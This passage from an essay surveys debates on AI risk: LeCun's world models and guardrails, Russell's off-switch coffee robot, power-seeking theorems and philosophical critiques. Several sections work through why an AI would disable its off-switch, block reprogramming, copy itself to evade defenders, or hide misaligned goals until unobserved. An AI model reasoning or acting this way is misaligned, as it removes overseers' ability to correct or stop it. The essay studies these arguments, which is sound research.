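where oₖ is the observation at step k, aₖ is the action, and oₖ₊₁ is what the robot observes next. The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The encoder can reduce it by leaving out whatever nobody could predict, such as the positions of the broken pieces. But it could also cheat by giving every observation the same embedding, which would make prediction perfect and useless. R is a penalty that prevents this, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

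To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf. It then predicts the embedding that each of several action sequences would lead to, and picks the sequence that ends closest to the goal. Predicting embeddings is much faster than generating video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, developed at Meta, needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable system that generates pixels needs about 4 minutes.

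Sixteen seconds is still too slow for tasks such as catching a falling cup. *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, a June 2026 Tech Times article, reported that papers from LeCun's own circle showed current models of this kind to be brittle. In September an AMI executive said the company was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Even if JEPA fails, LeCun could be right about the limits of LLMs. His alternative is so far a promising method for robots, and nobody has shown that it leads to general intelligence.

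### Timing and risk

LeCun and Chollet disagree about how long AGI will take. LeCun said at Brown that, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. Chollet predicted in the March 2026 interview that AGI would arrive by 2030.

A new architecture could bring the same dangers. AMI Labs says it aims to build systems that predict the consequences of their actions and plan sequences of actions to accomplish a task, "subject to safety guardrails". This is close to what Carlsmith means by planning. If such a system's world model included people and what they could do to stop it, the system would also have strategic awareness. A planner that searches for the sequence of actions that best achieves its goal fits the theory of instrumental convergence better than a chatbot does.

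Yann LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments, which he blamed on bad design (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). His confidence depends on whether engineers can build guardrails that work, and the limits of LLMs have no bearing on that.

If LLMs stall, researchers will have more time to work on safety, but some of what they have learned may not apply to other kinds of system. Developers now monitor LLMs partly by reading the reasoning the models write in ordinary language. A JEPA system plans by comparing lists of numbers, so it would leave no written reasoning to read.

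## The view that machines lack drives unless given them

Yann LeCun wants to build machines that plan towards goals, and he expects them to become more intelligent than people. He doesn't expect them to seize power, because he thinks the human desire for power comes from evolution and a machine won't have it unless somebody designs it that way. The psychologist Steven Pinker agrees. Unlike Roli and colleagues, who think no machine will want anything, both men accept that a machine could pursue almost any goal people gave it and doubt only that it would come to want domination by itself.

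### Where the desire for power comes from

Pinker makes this argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and *Popular Science* published an adapted passage as *We're told to fear robots*. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, which is competitive, so people have desires to dominate rivals and gather resources along with the ability to reason. He argues that a designed machine need not have those desires, just as jet planes fly better than eagles but aren't expected to seize livestock.

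In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador use evidence from animals to argue that intelligence doesn't produce a desire to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, and female orangutans don't seek dominance. Males of both species fight, mostly over females. Since males are not obviously cleverer than females, intelligence is a poor explanation of the difference, and LeCun and Zador suggest testosterone instead. Pinker had made a similar point in Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), complaining that few prophets of doom imagine AI developing "along female lines".

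Natural selection also explains why animals with hardly any intelligence try to stay alive. A fly dodges a hand without knowing what death is, because flies that didn't dodge left fewer offspring. Chess programs haven't been selected for survival in this way. A program that can beat every human player does nothing to stop someone closing it mid-game, since programs that resisted would not have had more descendants. If anything, developers select against resistance, as dog breeders do when they breed only from dogs that don't bite.

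The argument that machines lack drives because they did not evolve fits chess programs better than LLMs, which learn from text written by people, who did evolve. In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) lists "behaving properly" among the things LLMs are bad at, because they mimic the behaviour in their training data. A model might learn from histories and novels to cling to power. LeCun can reply that this is a fault of LLMs, which he wants to replace.

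A bigger difficulty is that Nick Bostrom accepts Pinker's premise, which resembles Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, and still expects machines to seek power as a means to other goals. Showing that machines have no inborn desire for power therefore does not answer his argument.

### A robot that fetches coffee

In autumn 2019, LeCun posted the article on Facebook and got a reply from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook. Zador joined in, as did Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

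Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. He framed the example as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choice in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Russell said the best solution is to press the button, however small the chance that the human would switch the robot off.

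The reasoning is the same in a gentler version where the robot can disable only its own off-switch. Suppose that the coffee is worth 1, and that if the robot leaves the switch alone, there is a 20% chance that someone will stop it before it gets the coffee. The expected rewards are

leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

disable the switch: 1.

A robot that maximises its expected reward will disable its off switch, even though it has no fear of death and no wish to dominate anyone. It would do so even if the chance of interference were only 0.1%, because its expected reward would be 1 with the switch disabled and 0.999 with the switch working.

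Now suppose the designers subtract a penalty, c, for touching the switch. Disabling it is then worth 1 − c, which is less than 0.8 if c is more than 0.2, so the robot leaves the switch alone above that threshold. In general, if the task is worth V and the chance of interference is p, the robot leaves the switch alone when the penalty exceeds pV.

LeCun thought this made the problem easy. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true but no reason to expect carmakers to leave out the brakes. He also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, and the coffee example partly supports this. If the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, disabling the switch is worth only 0.2, because it matters only for making the coffee more likely. A modest built-in penalty outweighs that. But a more important task needs a larger penalty. If the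 coffee were worth 100, the penalty would have to exceed 20.

Zador objected that attacking people is rarely the best plan, because they might retaliate. If an attack carried a 30% chance that others would stop the robot, the attack would be worth 0.7, less than the 0.8 from doing nothing. If the robot were too powerful to fear retaliation, it would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off-switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador's point about retaliation is sound, but the threat of retaliation protects people less as the robot becomes more capable. Once the robot can cut the risk from 30% to 10%, attacking is worth 0.9, more than doing nothing.

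LeCun's first answer to Russell was that the robot has no reason to preserve itself after it has delivered the coffee. That is true of the coffee robot, and it is a good argument for giving machines tasks that end. But many useful tasks don't end. Elliot Olds, whose comment opened the discussion, gave the example of a machine told to make as much money as possible in the stock market. Every extra day of trading could bring in more money, so the machine would always have a reason to keep running.

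### Whether people can correct a machine's goals

LeCun said designers would need a way to add new terms to a machine's objective when it misbehaved; he did not claim that they would think of every safeguard in advance. He said people have long experience of this kind of correction. Parents teach children how to behave, and legislators pass laws that make theft unattractive. Laws also restrain companies and governments, which he counts as superhuman entities. He expected machines to be much easier to correct than people, because engineers can edit their objectives directly, while laws can only change people's incentives.

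Russell thought there was no hope of working out the right objective beforehand and putting it into the machine. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that there are too many caveats to list, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. In the coffee example, a penalty of 0.3 for touching the switch does not stop the robot from locking the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch. Locking the door is worth 1, as disabling the switch was before the penalty. If the designers penalise that too, the robot might send its owner on a pointless errand, because it will choose the best option that they did not think to penalise.

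Designers could adopt a broader rule that penalises anything that makes people less likely to stop the robot. That rule would also penalise the robot for doing its job well, because people seldom switch off a robot that works.

Russell and LeCun also disagreed about what to learn from Facebook, where LeCun then worked. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that Facebook had therefore given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, although LeCun had said one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an objective without safeguards. LeCun saw this as an ordinary case of people noticing bad side effects and correcting them.

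The Facebook case supports both of them, since intelligent people made the mistake and then corrected it. But Facebook's software had no way to stop engineers from changing its objective. A more capable machine might have both a way and a reason to do so. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the coffee robot's owners will reprogram it to fetch tea before it reaches the coffee. Under the robot's current objective, allowing the change is worth 0.8 and preventing it is worth 1, as with the off-switch. A machine with a mistaken objective therefore has a reason to block LeCun's method of correcting mistakes. Designers can add a penalty for blocking it, but they have to get that penalty right before the machine is able to resist them.

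Russell gave the fossil fuel industry as an example of an entity that resists correction. He said oil companies had foreseen global warming decades ago and campaigned successfully against efforts to stop it, though nobody had designed them to threaten humanity. LeCun conceded that attempts to control companies and governments sometimes fail, and called this a more immediate existential threat than AI. That concession weakens his analogy, because the entities that most resemble a superhuman machine are the hardest to control by law.

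LeCun also argued that people could attack the hardware that even a superintelligent machine needs, and that a second machine built only to neutralise the first would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. He imagined these defenders as a police force with authority over AI systems but not over people. Bengio took Russell's worry to be that such machines would have weapons and might have faulty objectives themselves. A rogue machine might also have far more computing resources than the defender if it had copied itself on to thousands of other computers.

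Russell's own proposal was to stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine that is unsure what people value has a reason to leave things alone when it doesn't know what they are worth, and can have a reason to keep its off-switch working. Suppose a robot assigns an 80% chance that fetching the coffee is worth 1 to its owner, and a 20% chance that it would do harm worth −2, perhaps because the cup contains someone's medicine. The owner knows which is true and will stop the robot only if it is about to do harm. If the robot disables the switch, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If it leaves the switch alone, the owner prevents the harm and the expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The robot therefore does better with a working switch, even if its designers add no penalty for disabling it.

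This solution depends on the robot trusting its owner's judgement more than its own. A robot certain that it should fetch the coffee would gain nothing from the switch, and would again have a reason to disable the switch if it thought the owner might press it by mistake.

### Objective-driven AI

LeCun has since developed his idea of built-in safeguards into a design. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a "cost module" that measures the machine's discomfort as a single number, which the machine is designed to keep low over the long run. One part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, so training cannot change it. Another part, the critic, learns to predict the intrinsic cost of future situations.

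In the 2024 slides, LeCun calls the approach "objective-driven AI". The machine uses its world model to predict the states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ that a sequence of n actions would lead to. It then looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost, which in simplified form is

T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ).

T is the task objective, which measures how far the final state is from the goal. G is the guardrail cost, which applies at every step and is high for dangerous states. If the shortest route for delivering the coffee passes over a child's head, G is high for that route and the robot goes round. LeCun says the guardrails can't be altered and can make the machine "safe by construction", whereas developers try to make an LLM safe by further training.

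In August 2025 he compared guardrails for AI to the instincts that evolution gave animals. His examples included subservience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife, The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports.

The design has an advantage over an LLM, because the guardrails are a separate part of the machine and a user can't persuade it to ignore them. But they protect people only from what G measures. Engineers could write the rule about the knife as a minimum distance between the robot's arm and the nearest person. Nobody knows how to write a formula for subservience or empathy, so G would probably have to learn them from examples, and it would sometimes be wrong. If G misclassified one harmful plan in a million as safe, a machine that considered a billion harmful plans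 would find about a thousand that passed. The machine would choose one of them if that plan did the task better than any safe plan. LeCun's slides list learning the cost module and planning with an inaccurate world model among the problems still to solve.

Fixed guardrails are also hard to reconcile with his position in 2019, when he said that people must be able to update objectives because they can't foresee every consequence. He could answer that only engineers would be allowed to replace the guardrails. That would work only if the machine had no reason to stop them, which is the problem Russell raised.

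The cost module also shows how machines might come to have drives. According to Meta AI, the discomfort it measures includes damage to the machine itself. This is sensible, because a robot destroyed in a fall is expensive to replace, but it gives the machine a built-in reason to preserve itself. The argument from evolution shows that machines need not have such drives, but engineers may still find them useful enough to add.

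### Where the two sides part

Pinker also argues, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, against stories of machines that do harm by taking orders literally. He says such stories require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and a machine clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what its owners meant. He thinks interpreting people's intentions and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence.

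This conflicts with Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation. The coffee robot could understand that its owner wants the off-switch to work, but its objective gives that wish no weight. Pinker is right that machines don't inherit a lust for power from human evolution, but Russell's robot doesn't need one, because its task gives it a reason to resist interference.

LeCun accepted that such reasons could arise, but thought they would matter only if people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. By the end of the thread he and Russell agreed on a good deal, and LeCun suggested that they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine with a bad objective that was impossible to modify and enough power to threaten humanity. He thought the risk was low, because threats to human existence have to be designed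 as such. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell was not. If failure meant human extinction, the remaining 0.1% would be an expected loss of about 8 million lives, so even someone as confident as LeCun might want more research on safety.

Bengio now wants to avoid the problem by building machines without goals. According to a 2026 blog post, *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, he said at a summit in Delhi that AI should only make predictions, because goals could give it dangerous drives. LeCun still wants machines to have goals and still expects people to choose them. In LeCun and Manyika's 2026 interview, *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun said that even if AI systems become better scientists than people, "we will still be their boss".

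A reader commenting on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, a LessWrong post about a later exchange with LeCun, suggested that the main disagreement is about how much warning people will get, and whether companies would stop if they couldn't make AI safe. LeCun expects to solve the problem by trial and error, testing machines in isolated environments first. In the 2019 thread he compared AI to early jetliners, some of which lost their wings. Engineers could study the wreckage and build a stronger wing, and the aircraft had no way to interfere. His method should work for AI too, as long as people can still change the design after the first serious failure.

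## The view that the power-seeking theorems do not predict behaviour

Stuart Russell's coffee robot has a reason to disable its off-switch, but that example covers only one goal, and instrumental convergence is a claim about many. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) aims to prove a version of the claim. It cites the Facebook thread between Russell and LeCun as part of the dispute it is meant to clarify, and it shows that in a simple mathematical model, avoiding shutdown is best for most goals. The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it predicts how real AI systems will behave. Alexander Turner, the lead author, later had serious doubts of his own.

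### What the theorems prove

The model is a Markov decision process, like Russell's example, with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues keep the states and the possible moves fixed and vary the rewards, so that each set of rewards represents a different goal. They assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

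They define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there. In symbols,

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in state s now, V*(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can collect from s, and E is the average over many reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step ahead counts compared with one now, so a patient agent has γ close to 1. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward that the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

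Suppose that the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and gets ½ on average, so the power of the shutdown state is ½. An agent that can settle in any of three rooms will choose the best one, and the best of three random rewards is ¾ on average. Staying on therefore gives the agent more power than shutting down. The formula has no term for other agents or for control over them.

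The theorems also depend on a definition of "most" goals. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. In their sense, most goals favour one action over another if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

Suppose, for example, that a robot cares only about where it ends up. It can shut down, or it can stay on and settle in the kitchen, the library or the garden. It values these four outcomes at 10, 6, 3 and 1 in some order. Shutting down is worth 10, and is therefore the best choice, in six of the 24 possible orders, or one in four. In the other 18, one of the rooms is best.

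The proof works by swapping values. Whenever shutdown is worth the most, exchanging its value with the kitchen's gives an order in which the kitchen is worth the most. No two starting orders give the same result, so staying on is best in at least as many orders as shutdown is.

Turner and colleagues prove two general results in this way. The first is that, under most rearrangements, a state that offers more options has at least as much power as one that offers fewer. The second is that, under most rearrangements, an action that leads to more options is at least as likely to be optimal as one that leads to fewer, provided the agent has no other way of reaching the same states. One set of options counts as larger than another only if it contains a copy of the smaller set with the states relabelled, as the three rooms contain a copy of the single shutdown state.

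A further result covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. They tend to avoid any particular state that they can never leave, as long as they could settle elsewhere. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who is about to meet a ghost on the left can die at once or go right and reach thousands of other outcomes. Going right is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

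The option with more power is sometimes a detour, so the theorems are not true by definition. Suppose one road leads to a junction from which a driver can reach any of three towns, and a second road leads more directly to two of them. If she is very patient and her goal could be any of the towns, her power is ¾ at the junction and ⅔ on the second road. But the second road is the better choice for two of the three towns. Turner and colleagues give an example with this structure.

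These results are a good answer to the claim that only an evolved creature would avoid shutdown. Nothing in the model resembles fear or ambition, and the agent stays on because that leaves it more options. But LeCun's main reply to Russell was that designers would add safeguards. A reward function with a large enough penalty for touching the off-switch is one of the less common ones, and the theorems do not show how often designers will manage to choose such a function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

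### Agents that are not optimal

Real AI systems rarely follow optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, therefore replace optimality with a weaker condition, which they call retargetability. They treat an agent as a procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. Suppose that for every setting that leads to outcome A, there are n ways of rearranging it that lead to some outcome in a set B, and that no two of these rearrangements give the same setting. Then

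(number of settings that lead to B) ≥ n × (number of settings that lead to A).

For the robot, A is shutdown and B is the three rooms. Shutdown can swap values with any of the rooms, so n is 3, and the formula gives the ratio of 18 to 6.

Many kinds of procedure meet this condition. Suppose Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. A player that picks one of the three at random meets the condition, and so does a player whose setting is a number from 1 to 6 and who dies only if the number is 1. A player that dies whatever its setting does not meet it. This breadth makes the theorem more general, but it also shows how little "seeking power" means here. The random player has no interest in staying alive, and usually survives only because it survives in two of the three outcomes.

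Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable systems to be more retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player collects items from a series of rooms. A learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so developers can't get it to fetch an item from another room by offering a reward. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much better, so changing the rewards can send it to other rooms. Similarly, a weak agent may accept shutdown only because it can't work out how to prevent it, so good behaviour by weak agents is poor evidence about what stronger ones will do.

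### From staying on to taking over

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) raises five challenges to results of this kind, and his 2026 paper raises three. One of them, which he calls premise shifting, is that proving an AI would avoid shutdown doesn't prove it would disempower humanity.

The difference matters for the same reason as in his bank robber example. Anyone who argues from the theorems to a catastrophe must show that agents will want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they will be willing to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

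Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they don't derive this from the theorems. They also say they don't yet have a formal understanding of when power-seeking agents disempower others. Thorstad thinks shutdown avoidance belongs at a later stage of the argument about risk, because it could explain why people would fail to stop a machine already trying to take over, but not why the machine would try.

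Thorstad rejects a possible defence of the theorems, that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can. He replies that people also like to keep their options open, and few of them try to rule the world. He adds, citing the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering people might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Saying that the theorems are about power doesn't help the defence either, because in the theorems' sense of "power", an agent that wants to save the whales also has a reason to seek it.

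Thorstad is right about this gap, but shutdown avoidance still matters. Developers expect to make mistakes and rely on being able to switch a system off and correct it. Shutdown avoidance doesn't cause harm by itself, but it removes this safeguard and so makes any mistake more dangerous.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but often doesn't help to predict what an agent will do, because in many situations no suitable measure of power ranks the agent's options. A large sum of money and command of a small army, for example, would let an agent do different things, and which is more useful depends on its goal. The paper holds that predictions are more likely to succeed for agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. That makes sense, because an agent with absolute power could do anything it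 could have done with less.

If this is right, the theory works best in the situation that Carlsmith fears most. But it would still predict only that power is useful to the agent. An agent offered absolute power might turn it down because of the effect on everyone else. The paper's author also says that the aim is not to defend the whole argument for catastrophe.

### How to count outcomes

In his objection about threat durability, Thorstad argues that developers could easily remove a danger of the kind the theorems describe. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with a region called Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, but it can move freely between a large number of states inside, and in each it does something harmless, such as counting sheep.

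Suppose the robot can choose between the three rooms and a Dreamland of 30 states. If each of the 33 outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, the chance that its favourite is in Dreamland is 30 in 33, or about 91%. The reasoning that led us to expect the robot to avoid shutdown now leads us to expect it to enter Dreamland and stay there.

Thorstad thinks this leaves the defenders of the theorems with two bad choices. If they accept the prediction, the danger is easy to remove, because developers can build a Dreamland and teach their agents about it. If they reject it, they presumably think that a sensible agent would see all 30 states as nearly equivalent and treat Dreamland like an off-switch. But then the number of states in a region is a poor guide to whether an agent will go there, and we have no reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown just because it is only one state.

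The prediction about Dreamland is surely wrong. A robot that wants to deliver coffee does not care how many sheep it has counted. The defenders' best reply is to count the things an agent might care about instead of counting states. Turner and Tadepalli do this in part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward depends only on which items the player holds at the end. The first room has a key, and a player that explores three more rooms can also get a sword. If the player stays in the first room because it values the key more than the sword, swapping those values will make it leave to get the sword. This argument does not depend on how many different screens the player could see.

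Dreamland does not attract an agent with goals of this kind, because it contains no coffee or swords, however many states it has. The agent has as much reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid being switched off, so building a Dreamland would not solve the problem.

This reply answers the objection but makes the theorems less general, because they now cover only goals about the world outside the machine. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* observes that results that rely on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals give only limited support to instrumental convergence as Bostrom stated it. Still, it is reasonable to assume that the machines companies are likely to build will have goals about the outside world, since nobody would pay much for a robot that cared only about things it imagined.

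### Values that an agent has learned

The objection that Thorstad calls motivational inertness is the most damaging. An agent acts on the values it has, and facts about rearrangements of those values may be no help in predicting what it will do. He imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder. He values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways of rearranging the four values, 18 would make him prefer one of the crimes, the same proportion as made the robot prefer staying on.

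Nobody would conclude that Thorstad had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn rather than being assigned at random. If he thought of ten more crimes, the share of rearrangements that favour crime would rise to 13 in 14, but he would be no more likely to commit one. He thinks a superintelligent machine could likewise learn that it is better to shut down than to disempower humanity, even if its moral learning and training data were far from perfect.

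The objection also applies to Turner and Tadepalli's theorem. Most positions of a steering wheel would take a car off the road, but most cars stay on it because drivers choose the position. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate the objection, noting that some rearrangements of the rewards may be more likely than others in practice.

But AI developers have less control than drivers. They choose the training data and rewards, and hope the system learns the goals they intended. The risk therefore depends largely on how badly this can go wrong. Thorstad uses the name "argument from misalignment" for the claim that developers will soon deploy many systems with goals that people don't want, and that such systems will probably pursue some things far enough to disempower humanity.

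Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A machine that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but not dangerous. A catastrophe requires a machine that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that getting it would outweigh the harm.

Thorstad accepts that training can produce strange behaviour. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing few dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head so it saw none. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys as a goal in itself and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But these were very simple systems. LLMs learn from text about almost every human concern, and he thinks they are much less likely to make mistakes like these.

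Thorstad illustrated this with an example of Russell's, in which a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with this aim, and asked whether it would consider doing the same. Its reply was that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering.

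The answer is good evidence that the model understood what people want from a cure for cancer, but weaker evidence about how a machine with power would act, since a swindler can also explain why fraud is wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected people to penalise bad behaviour. It would then earn high rewards in training, which would reinforce those misaligned goals. On this account, a system with good values and a system hiding bad ones would both be expected to give a reassuring answer.

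But the argument applies only to systems that already have far-reaching misaligned goals and understand their own situation. Thorstad doubts that training will produce goals misaligned enough to be catastrophic. Neither his single conversation with GPT-4o nor the possibility of deception shows whether he is right.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to apply the theorems to agents that learn their goals. They considered only the goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training, rather than every possible goal. These are the reward functions under which that behaviour would have been optimal, and they called them the training-compatible goal set.

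This set can include goals that the developers did not intend. In the video game CoinRun, an agent got a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can shut down or carry on but can't return to any state it visited in training. Training gave it no information about the rewards in the new states, so swapping those rewards with one another always produces another goal that fits the training equally well.

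Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10, once, for shutting down, and a reward of 4 each time it visits a certain room. It can return to the room again and again, but it discounts later rewards, so all its visits together are worth only twice the reward for one visit. The room is then worth 8 in total, and shutting down is better. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 4 and the room is worth 20, so the agent will stay on.

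If there are n rooms like this, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is 75% for three rooms and 99% for 99 rooms.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for research into how realistic they are. One is that rewards are never negative, but developers often subtract a little reward at every step to make an agent finish sooner, and an agent that learned to treat each step as a loss might prefer to shut down. They also assume that the agent is patient and that it learns a goal at all.

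The most important assumption is that training picks a goal at random, with every goal that fits the training equally likely. Like a learner with no inductive bias, an agent whose goal was chosen this way would have arbitrary preferences about everything in its new surroundings, not just its off-switch. Trained systems usually generalise much better than that, because their design and the training process favour some goals over others.

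When the researchers moved the coin, for example, the CoinRun agent kept following a habit that had worked before, rather than behaving randomly. It was the wrong habit, so an agent that generalises consistently may still not do what its developers intended. To find out whether training tends to produce dangerous goals, researchers have to study which goals it favours. Other counting arguments about training face the same difficulty.

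### Turner's later view

In 2022 Turner had few doubts about what his theorems implied. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, he predicted that most objectives one could write down for a highly intelligent AI would give it a reason to take over the world. He put the chance that AI with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity within fifty years at roughly 70%, though he did not present the full case for that figure.

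By March 2024 Turner had changed his mind about much of this. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), he wrote that AI alignment was "partially founded on fundamentally confused ideas". He said that he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems" because of the common belief that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward.

Turner now thinks this belief confuses the reward used to train a network with the goal the network learns. In reinforcement learning, a reward changes a network to make it more likely to repeat what it just did. The network may or may not learn to pursue the reward itself. The CoinRun agent got its rewards for reaching coins, but it learned to run to the end of the level. A theorem about the best way to maximise a reward function therefore does not directly describe agents trained with that function.

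Turner had once argued online with a critic who thought it misguided to reason about optimal policies at all. He later conceded that he had been "very wrong to disagree". But he still thought the theorems showed something interesting about an agent's internal goals, as distinct from the rewards its developers use. He also thought his paper with Tadepalli, unlike the original paper, had a chance of applying to realistic agents.

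That assessment seems fair. If a machine plans ahead and cares about outcomes in the world, staying on will be useful for most of the goals it might have, even if nobody gives it a survival instinct. This is a precise version of what Thorstad calls Goal Realization, which hardly anyone disputed. Predicting whether a particular machine will resist shutdown also requires knowing what its training has taught it to care about, including how much it minds resisting people.

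## The view that rational agents need not converge on the same means

The power-seeking theorems apply only to agents that fit a particular mathematical model. Bostrom's thesis is about intelligent agents in general, and several philosophers have attacked it in that general form. They ask whether rationality by itself gives an agent with unknown goals any reason to protect itself, keep its goals or gather power.

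### Random desires

If the orthogonality thesis is true, we can infer nothing about what a machine wants from its intelligence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow therefore imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with random desires, and uses decision theory to work out what she would probably do.

Gallow calls each way that everything might turn out a "world", and uses a number to measure how well each world satisfies Sia's desires. He assumes that the expected number is the same for every world, and that each number is as likely to be above that average as below it by any given amount. He also assumes that learning how much Sia likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much she likes the others. Gallow counts Sia's choice as part of the world it leads to, so she might prefer earning money to stealing the same amount, or the reverse.

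Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. Biases appear only when she has at least three options or faces a series of choices.

One bias is towards leaving less to chance. If Sia's liking for each world follows the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ, then the standard deviation of the value she places on an option is

σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the worlds that the option might lead to. The square root is 1 for an option with a certain result, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two results, and 0.5 for a lottery with four equally likely results. The lottery's value is an average of four random numbers, which is rarely extreme, so the lottery is seldom Sia's favourite and seldom the option she likes least. Offered all three, she picks the certain result about 38% of the time, the coin toss 33% and the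 lottery 29%.

Sia is also biased towards preserving her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose a. She is comparing three worlds: a with her old desires, b with her old desires, and a with her new desires. If her liking for each world follows the same distribution, each is equally likely to be her favourite. Two of the three involve keeping her desires, so she keeps them two times in three.

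Her last bias is towards keeping later choices open, as in the power-seeking theorems. If ten prizes appear, one a day, and taking one ends the game, she passes up the first prize 90% of the time.

Gallow does not think these biases amount to a tendency to seize power. An attempt to wipe out humanity might leave a great deal to chance, because nobody can be sure how people would respond. People might also help to satisfy some of Sia's desires even if they threaten others. And a bias towards further choices is different from a bias towards survival. Sia might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if she lives, gives her the same choice again. She will probably play the roulette, because that path has more choices.

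He also points out that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. A person asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

Agents that don't converge on the same means could still be dangerous. Gallow proves that if Sia has n options, she chooses each of them with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If one of four options is a catastrophe, the chance that she picks it is at least 12.5%, which is too high a risk to accept. But with 20 options the guaranteed minimum is only about one in 500,000, and the number of options depends on how finely we divide them.

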